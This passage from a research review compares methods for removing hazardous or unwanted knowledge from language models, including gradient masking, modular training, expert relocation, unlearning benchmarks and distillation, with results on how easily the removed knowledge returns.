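Missing even a few Spanish stories made the model trained with ordinary filtering much better at Spanish. The model trained with selective gradient masking improved far more slowly as the number of missed stories rose. When the classifier missed 1% of them, the masked model was almost as bad at Spanish as one trained with a perfect filter. Its English was slightly worse, at about the level the model with the 99% filter had reached four fifths of the way through training.

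To express how much the model had learned from the missed stories, Shilov and colleagues asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to do equally well:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need / Spanish tokens the classifier missed

When the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the masked model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7%. A filtered model's leakage is always 100%, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

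Suppose the same rate applied to the case where 200 documents teach a fact and the classifier misses 40. Those 40 would teach the model about as much as a quarter of one document, well short of the five it needs to learn the fact. It would take about 750 missed documents to teach as much as five. This is only an illustration, because the rate was measured for a language rather than a single fact, and it is based on how well the model predicts text.

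Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that continued, it would help offset the larger number of missed documents in large training sets. But even the largest of these models is tiny, and the missed Spanish stories look just like the ones the classifier caught. Hazardous passages in a cookery forum may look less like the documents a classifier catches, so they might not be absorbed as easily.

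There is some evidence that absorption can also handle a different kind of miss. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports small experiments in which a monitor that recognized only some forms of cheating was enough to suppress other forms too.

#### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so the labeling mistakes were real. For example, an article labeled as medicine could contain a lot of biology.

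The experiment compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labeled as biology, while the strict one also removed those labeled as medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment. The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. On the neighboring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. It apparently learned some medicine and chemistry from articles the strict filter removed, but learned less biology from them than the weakly filtered model did.

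The method slowed learning in general. Shilov and colleagues put the slowdown at 5% of the training compute in one part of their paper and 6% in another. Both filtered models ended up slightly better at general subjects than the unfiltered one, because more of their training was on those subjects.

They also measured how much further training brought each model's biology back to the level of the unfiltered model:

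| Removal method | Biology text needed to recover |
| --- | --- |
| RMU after ordinary training | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Wikipedia's biology articles contain about 137 million tokens, so the masked model had to train on about two thirds as much biology as the original training data contained. After RMU, a tenth of the original amount was enough, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still there. Masking was no harder to reverse than strict filtering, although the masked model started out worse at biology. Some of its resistance may also have come from being a slightly weaker model overall. Shilov and colleagues examined this possibility but did not fully rule it out.

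The models were too small for WMDP to give useful results, so all these figures measure how well the models predict text, not how well they answer dangerous questions. The researchers expect that a masked model, like a filtered one, could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

### Give each subject its own module

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into GRAM, which adds a small module to a model for each sensitive subject. Text about virology always updates the virology module and only sometimes updates the shared core. The developer can turn a module off for the public and leave it on for, say, a vaccine laboratory. One training run can serve several groups of users, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each group.

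Researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a less common programming language. Their score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on the removed subjects as well as the tested model does. A lower score means more thorough removal. Even a good removal leaves the score well above zero, because general language skills help with any text. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, a model still scored 0.65 on one topic that had been filtered out of its training data.

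When all the data was labeled, GRAM and filtering removed about the same amount of knowledge. When half was unlabeled, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85. The filter had to treat unlabeled text as harmless, so the model learned the sensitive subjects from it. GRAM let unlabeled text update every module as well as the core, and the relevant module seems to have absorbed much of what that text taught. Roland and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested this explanation directly.

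In experiments with complete labels, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Both methods removed more, relative to an ordinary model, as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which any text can teach, while larger ones also learn specialist facts found only in specialist text. They didn't repeat the experiment with missing labels at the larger sizes, although a developer with an imperfect filter would most want those results.

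Their recovery test was also mild, using about half a million tokens. They expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore the removed subjects, as with filtered models.

### Move the knowledge after training

Selective gradient masking and GRAM both have to be in place before training starts. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge into a removable part of models that other developers had already trained. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them.

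Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to each layer. These begin as copies of the experts that the router uses more for hazardous text than for general text. In the next round of training, hazardous text can update only the new experts. General text is processed without them, so the old experts are trained on general skills while their hazardous knowledge fades. The training also encourages the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then removes them and uses a light round of RMU to clean up what remains.

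Nobody has to know which documents originally taught the model. Jin and colleagues used the WMDP collection of papers as examples of hazardous text, and hoped that everything related to them would move too. These are their results for biology with one of the three models, Qwen3.5, in percent:

| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| RMU alone | 44.1 | 82.4 |
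| RMU alone, then further training | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| New experts cut out | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| New experts cut out, then RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| The same, then further training | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| Further training with the new experts put back, then cut out again | 42.8 | 78.7 |

The further training used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material. It still brought back most of what RMU had suppressed. They emphasize the comparison between 78.3% for RMU and 42.8% for REX.

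That comparison applies to a developer who trains the model further before releasing it. The developer can put the new experts back during training to absorb any hazardous knowledge that returns, then cut them out again. Someone who downloads the model doesn't have those experts. The closest test of what that person could do is the row that ends at 63.0%, and nobody in that test was even trying to restore the biology.

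The 63.0% is almost exactly the score from before the RMU cleanup, and the same happened with one of the other two models. So the knowledge removed with the experts may have remained absent, while the effect of the RMU cleanup was reversed. But cutting out the experts had reduced the model's score above chance by only about a third. The rest of the knowledge was in other parameters, some of which the relocation never touches. The 32.4% therefore makes REX's removal look much more complete than it is.

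The 32.4% is also lower than the 46% a model could get by always choosing the longest answer. RMU probably disrupted how the model handles biology questions, as well as any knowledge behind the answers.

### Why the retrained model is the wrong target

Suppose 200 documents teach a fact and a developer has found 160 of them. A model retrained without those 160 still learns the fact from the other 40. If selective gradient masking removes the fact from a second model, that model fails the retrain standard, even though only the second model lacks the fact.

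These methods all try to remove what unnamed sources taught, so researchers judge them against other targets. In the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues used a model trained with a perfect filter, which is whole-concept removal. They could train that model because they knew the language of every story. Nobody had a perfect list of Wikipedia's biology passages, so for Wikipedia they compared how much biology knowledge each model had lost at the same level of general ability. Jin and colleagues used test scores before and after further training.

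A developer can test in advance how well a removal method works when some sources are missed. If 200 sources are known, the developer can leave 40 of them in the data without labels, apply the method using the other 160, and test whether the model still has the knowledge. Goel and colleagues suggest summarizing such results by the smallest share of the bad data that a developer has to identify for the method to do nearly as well as it would with all of it identified, for example to reach 90% of the best result.

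Choosing the 40 only at random would be a mistake, because the sources missed in practice have things in common. Leaving out all the forum posts, or all the documents in one language, would be a harder and more realistic test. For methods that work during training, each test needs at least one training run, so most developers could afford it only with small models.

Methods that target knowledge beyond the named sources can also remove too much. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, 57% to 75% of the fall in general knowledge came from ten biology and health subjects, which account for only 15% of the questions. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, but a hospital or a biology teacher would notice it. A standard that requires removal beyond the named documents therefore needs separate minimum scores for the neighboring subjects, since an average over all subjects can hide most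 of the damage.

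## Testing the criteria on unlearning after training

Small models take little compute to retrain, so some researchers have used retraining to check whether unlearning can match a retrained model and how useful such a match is.

### The order of training stages

Most language models are trained in stages, such as general text, then instructions, then safety training. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that the order of these stages can prevent a common type of unlearning method from meeting the retrain standard. They call a method local if it relies only on gradients from the forget set, meaning the directions in which changing the parameters would raise or lower the error on those examples. Gradient ascent and NPO are local, and they need little compute because the amount doesn't grow with the retain set.

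Their test for a match is simpler than the ε and δ condition. It compares one unlearned model with one retrained model on m test inputs:

(1/m) Σ ‖Pred(unlearned, xᵢ) − Pred(retrained, xᵢ)‖² ≤ ε

The theorem is about a linear model with so many parameters that many different settings fit the data equally well. Training has two stages. Each fits its own dataset while staying close to the parameters that the previous stage produced:

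‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

Two copies of a model train on datasets A and B in opposite orders and finish with slightly different parameters. Both then undergo the same gradient ascent on the same forget set.

Gradient ascent makes an error grow in proportion to its current size, so it magnifies small differences between the copies. Suppose their predictions on one example are off by 0.01 and 0.02, and each step multiplies each error by 1.1. After 50 steps the errors are about 1.17 and 2.35, and the gap between them has grown from 0.01 to 1.17. Yu and colleagues prove that after enough steps t, the average squared gap on test data is at least a constant times (1 + ρ)²ᵗ, where ρ is positive and depends partly on the step size and the forget set. Once this squared gap exceeds 4ε, the two copies can't both be within ε of the same retrained model.

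At least one copy would still miss even if each had its own target, which a defender of the standard could propose because retraining also depends on the order. The distance between the two targets is fixed, while the distance between the unlearned copies keeps growing. A better objection is that the theorem depends on long runs. Gradient ascent on a linear model keeps pushing predictions away from the right answers, so it would eventually overshoot any target. A careful developer would stop after a few steps, when the theorem may not yet apply.

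Yu and colleagues took five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and trained each on four datasets in turn: general instructions, facts about invented authors, school math problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set, and their place in the training order varied from first to last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, one pass of unlearning weakened the refusals least when they had come last. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by only 2.9 when they had come last. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on math accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders.

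The training order also affected how far the forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught a model two phrasings of the same kind of answer, then made it unlearn one of them. The other phrasing also faded in two of the six training orders but survived in the other four.

These experiments show that the same data and the same unlearning method can give different results. Yu and colleagues didn't try to measure how far any of the models was from a retrained one. Their results also don't cover methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for unlearning during the original training, or certified procedures that need more access to the model or data. The theorem doesn't apply to RMU, for example, because RMU also uses harmless text. But a developer who starts from somebody else's model may not know the order of its training stages, and then has no guarantee that a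 local method will match retraining.

### The random seed moves the target

Even with the stages in a fixed order, a different random seed produces a different retrained model. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in small image classifiers in *The Unseen Threat*. In one experiment, they deleted 100 of 1,000 training images and retrained three times. The retrained models got 8.3% of the deleted images wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. An unlearned model that got 12% wrong would be within the normal range, but a developer with only one retrained model to compare it with might reject it. When they deleted about 2,500 images in a larger experiment, the standard deviation was only 0.6 points.

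The original model's seed matters as well. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, point out that researchers often train one model and then run an unlearning method on it several times. If Z is the score after unlearning and T is the seed of the original training, the total variance is

Var(Z) = Var(E[Z | T]) + E[Var(Z | T)]

Repeated unlearning runs from one model don't measure how much results vary between original models. The problem is worst for selective synaptic dampening, which involves no randomness and so gives the same result every time on the same model. Its results varied widely when Lanyon and colleagues applied it to image classifiers trained from 11 different seeds. They recommend testing every method on several original models, though they compared only one example of each way of testing.

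The extra seeds are necessary for showing that a method works in general, but not for deciding whether to approve a single release, because a regulator can test that model directly for the hazardous knowledge.

### Matching scores, different knowledge

In their larger experiment, Hsu and colleagues created a simple case of redundant support by deleting half the images of one class from CIFAR-10. The retrained model learned the class from the other half, so it still recognized 90.5% of the deleted images.

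They compared the unlearned models with the retrained one by measuring each model's accuracy on the deleted images, the remaining training images and new images, as well as the accuracy of a membership inference attack. They also counted how many passes of further training each model needed to roughly match the original model's performance on the deleted images.

| Method | Deleted images it gets wrong | Average gap from retrained model | Passes needed to recover |
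| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | 9.5% | 0 | 17 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.4% | 21.3 points | 1 |
| NegGrad+ | 14.0% | 2.7 points | 1 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 66.5% | 20.7 points | 7 |
| RURK | 14.6% | 2.7 points | More than 30 |

NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. RURK, the method developed by Hsu and colleagues, also trains the model to stop recognizing slightly altered versions of the deleted images. The two methods come almost equally close to the retrained model on the four accuracies, but NegGrad+ recovers after one pass, while RURK hasn't recovered after 30. Under a strict reading of the retrain standard, RURK's resistance is a defect too, because the retrained model recovers sooner than RURK does.

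The altered images reveal another difference. Let m be the unlearned model, a the retrained model, and x′ a random, barely visible alteration of a deleted image whose correct label is y. Hsu and colleagues define residual knowledge as

r = Pr[m(x′) = y] / Pr[a(x′) = y]

A ratio above 1 means the unlearned model recognizes the altered copies more often than the retrained model does. The paper found residual knowledge for over 7% of the deleted CIFAR-10 images. It also proves, under some assumptions about the data, that two models drawn from distributions meeting the ε and δ condition can still disagree near a deleted example.

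Some of that disagreement is probably normal, because two retrained models with different seeds would also disagree on some altered images. One of them would then have a ratio above 1 even though neither was trained on the data to be removed. The 7% would be stronger evidence if reported alongside the same figure for pairs of retrained models. Anyone checking a language model can still apply the same idea by rewording questions.

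### Harmless training can bring knowledge back

A model that never learned a fact shouldn't start stating it after training on unrelated text. Unlearned models sometimes do, and researchers call this benign relearning. In Jin and colleagues' results for RMU, for example, the biology knowledge mostly returned after ordinary instruction training.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that when harmless further training brings back unlearned knowledge, the form of the training sentences matters more than their topic. The usual explanation had been that text on a related topic restores the knowledge. They used TOFU, a benchmark with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and unlearned everything about ten of them. They then compared further training on other facts about the same authors with further training on questions worded like the deleted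 ones but about different people. The similarly worded questions brought back the deleted names more readily with all three unlearning methods. In one comparison, a few updates on these questions restored names that training on the related facts never did.

An earlier benchmark found that training on related topics caused more relearning, but it gave some datasets more training steps than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave each dataset the same number of steps, most of the difference disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless filler text restored about as much of the trivia as passages about the books did.

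The proposed explanation is that the forget set is repetitive. Many of its answers begin with the same words, such as "The full name of the author is", so unlearning can make an answer less likely by suppressing those words while barely changing the probability of the name. Measurements of the error on each part of the answer support this. Training on similarly worded answers then restores the shared opening, and the model gives the name again.

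Yoon and colleagues' remedy is to paraphrase the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the model has to lose the names themselves. After 50 steps of unlearning with paraphrases, the names did not return in their test. The model also kept more of its other abilities, averaging 0.31 instead of 0.16 on the remaining authors, probably because it needed fewer steps to forget. However, the test used short facts in a rigid format, and hazardous documents are already much more varied.

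A standard should therefore require a model's score to stay about the same after some ordinary further training. That training should include harmless text in the same format as the exam questions, because choosing text only by topic could miss the effect.

### Overwritten facts can return

Sometimes the goal of unlearning is to restore old knowledge. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025) started with a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that correctly answered 65% of questions about 50 real people. They trained it on 3,000 passages containing false facts about those people, then tried to make it unlearn the passages. Because the false passages came last in training, the original model shows what successful removal should look like, and no retraining is needed.

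In one version, the false passages lowered accuracy to 45.7%. NPO brought it back to 63.4%, although nothing in the unlearning data stated the correct facts. Gradient ascent lowered it further, to 35.3%. Of the answers that the false passages had made wrong, NPO restored 73% and gradient ascent 21%. Most of the rest changed to a new wrong answer. A version of gradient ascent that limits changes on other text (KL) restored 39%.

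The methods would have scored much closer together on a test that only checked whether the false answers were gone. The false answer remained in 6% of cases after NPO and 12% after gradient ascent.

The kinds of facts that the original model knew well, such as people's citizenship, were more likely to return than causes of death or awards. The experiment's design also helped NPO, because Rezaei and colleagues applied the false training and the unlearning to the same small set of added parameters. No method worked when they corrupted the model more broadly by inserting five people's names into unrelated encyclopedia passages. This corruption lowered accuracy on facts about those people from 67% to 31%, and after unlearning it was between 28% and 32%.

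NPO's success suggests that training a model on false versions of hazardous knowledge may not remove it. The true facts were still in the model after each false one had appeared 60 times, and the right adjustment to the parameters made most of the true facts available again.

### When the forget set doesn't match the model

People who request a removal usually can't see what the model has learned, so their requests can leave out facts it has learned or include facts it hasn't. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, call this forget-set misalignment and tested both kinds. For each of 20 invented authors from TOFU, they divided 15 facts into three groups of five. The model had learned the first two groups but not the third. An incomplete request covered only the first group, and an over-broad request covered the first and third.

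They ran 60 steps of gradient ascent on each request and measured the average probability that the model gave to the words of the correct answers:

| Facts | Before unlearning | After incomplete request | After over-broad request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but left out | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

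After the incomplete request, the model forgot the omitted facts only slightly more than it forgot facts about unrelated authors. So it was getting worse in general rather than extending the request to everything it knew about the person. A developer who looked only at the fall from 0.996 to 0.624 could easily mistake this damage for successful forgetting.

Adding facts that the model had never learned hardly changed how well it forgot the requested ones, but did much more damage to its knowledge about other authors. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the gradients. The gradient for a fact the model knows is fairly specific to that fact, while the gradient for a fact it never learned overlaps more with those for everything else, so following it damages knowledge in general.

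A developer dealing with a hazardous subject might reasonably collect every relevant paper to be safe. If the model never learned much of that material, unlearning it could damage the model without removing any knowledge. Filtering doesn't have this problem, because deleting a document that would have taught the model nothing does no harm.

Kim and colleagues' method, CONFS, builds a forget set without the training data by questioning the model. It collects the model's statements about a person, breaks them into single facts, asks follow-up questions, and drops answers that the model doesn't give consistently. Even then, 54% of the forget set consisted of things the model had never learned, compared with 68% and 91% for two other methods that don't use the training data. For hazardous knowledge, the forget set would also be a dangerous document, and it would have gaps if the model withheld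 some of what it had learned.

### Facts that follow from other facts

A model may still be able to deduce a fact after unlearning, even if the forget set correctly identified that fact. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, count a fact as deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows from the other facts the model retains, given a set of logical rules.

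In their example, the fact to remove is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Suppose the model also knows these four facts:

1. Camila's husband is Xavier Ross.
2. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
3. Xavier's child is Wyatt.
4. Wyatt's mother is Camila.

One of the rules is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y. By this rule, facts 1 and 2 are enough to recover the deleted fact. Facts 1 and 3 are also enough, and so is fact 4 alone. The developer therefore has to remove fact 4 and either fact 1 or both of facts 2 and 3. Removing fact 2 alone wouldn't help, because fact 2 follows from fact 3. This is the same requirement as breaking every sufficient set of documents, applied to facts instead.

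Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on four models that had learned 400 family relationships and 300 other facts about 100 invented people. For each of 55 relationships, they found several of the smallest groups of facts whose removal would prevent the model from deducing it. They then took the group closest to what the method had removed, and measured what share of that group was gone and what share of the facts outside it survived. No method reached 80% on both measures for any model. Gradient ascent on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 came closest, keeping an average of 77% of the facts outside the group when it removed at least 80% of the group.

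Even a score of 80% on the first measure would be a failure under their own definition. The groups are minimal, so if any member of the nearest group remains, the deleted fact still follows from what the model knows. The models are also old and small.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to remove the supporting facts deliberately from two recent models, using relationships from the Harry Potter novels. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings can still infer it if it retains the fact that they have the same parents. The researchers questioned each model and examined its internal activations to find chains of facts that lead to each deleted one. They gave each fact a weight that rises with the model's confidence in it, then chose the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain they had found.

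They compared removing this minimum cut with removing only the target facts and with removing every supporting fact they had found. The results below are for a version of NPO that also trains on retained data. The chain score runs from 0, if the supporting chains are as strong as before, to 1, if all are broken. The next column shows the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer didn't change.

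| Model and facts removed | Chain score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5, targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5, all support found | 0.95 | 61% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5, minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 89% |
| Gemma 4, targets only | 0.39 | 93% | 78% |
| Gemma 4, all support found | 1.00 | 20% | 66% |
| Gemma 4, minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% | 74% |

For Qwen, the minimum cut gives up little of the chain score and avoids most of the damage. It works less well for Gemma, perhaps partly because the search found only 1,376 valid chains, while a separate search of a map of the novels found 2,794.

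An average score also hides surviving chains. Qwen had about 32 chains per target in the map. If a score of 0.88 meant that 88% of them were broken and the rest were intact, about four would remain, and one is enough to recover the fact. The average score across five methods also fell as the list of targets grew, from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. A hazardous subject would involve far more than 200 facts, and many of the supporting facts would be ordinary science.

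### Train a new model to imitate the unlearned one

Unlearning often leaves suppressed knowledge in a model's parameters. One response is to discard those parameters and use distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes experiments in which the teachers were unlearned models and each student started from random parameters. Knowledge that no longer affects the teacher's outputs cannot pass to the student, although anything the teacher still reveals can.

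The experiments used three unlearning methods, including RMU, on models trained on English and Korean or on English and arithmetic. They compared how quickly the teacher, the student and a model trained on filtered data learned what had been removed. The model trained on filtered data was the gold standard, so the target was removal of the whole concept. The students relearned more slowly than their teachers.

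This resistance takes a lot of compute to achieve, because each student trained on the same dataset for as many steps as the original model. The method therefore gives up most of the compute savings that make unlearning attractive. It could still be worthwhile when nobody can sort the training data well enough to filter it, because the developer needs only enough examples to apply unlearning to the teacher. A developer who already planned to distill a large model into a smaller one could apply unlearning to the large one first with little extra compute.

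### Where the criteria disagree

Few of these experiments measured more than two of the six criteria on the same model:

| Removal | Retrain standard | Breaking every sufficient set | Ignorance level | Recovery cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NegGrad+ on half an image class | Nearly met | Failed | Failed, with 86% of deleted images recognized | One pass |
| RURK on the same images | Nearly met | Failed | Failed, with 85% recognized | More than 30 passes |
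| Gradient ascent on authors' names | Not measured | Not measured | Passed direct questions, failed after harmless training | A few updates |
| NPO on false passages | Nearly met on accuracy | Not measured | 6% of false answers remained | Not measured |
| Minimum cut on Qwen3.5 | Not measured | Partly met | Not measured | Not measured |
| Distilled students | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Higher than for their teachers |

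Nobody calculated degrees of responsibility. Whole-concept removal leads to the same conclusion as the retrain standard for the false passages, because the forget set contained all of them, but to the opposite conclusion for the images, where half the class remained in the data.

The choice of criterion can change which unlearning method a regulator would prefer. After gradient ascent on the image class, the model got 61% of the deleted images wrong, so a regulator who tested only how it labeled images would prefer gradient ascent to RURK. However, this model was the furthest from the retrained one in the table of image results, and a single pass of further training undid the removal. A regulator who measured how much further training it took to recover the knowledge would prefer RURK by a wide margin.

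Deep unlearning conflicts with the retrain standard by design. A model retrained without any statement that Ron and Ginny are siblings could still work it out from who their parents are. Deep unlearning requires a model to lose that ability, even if it also loses some of what it knows about the rest of the family.
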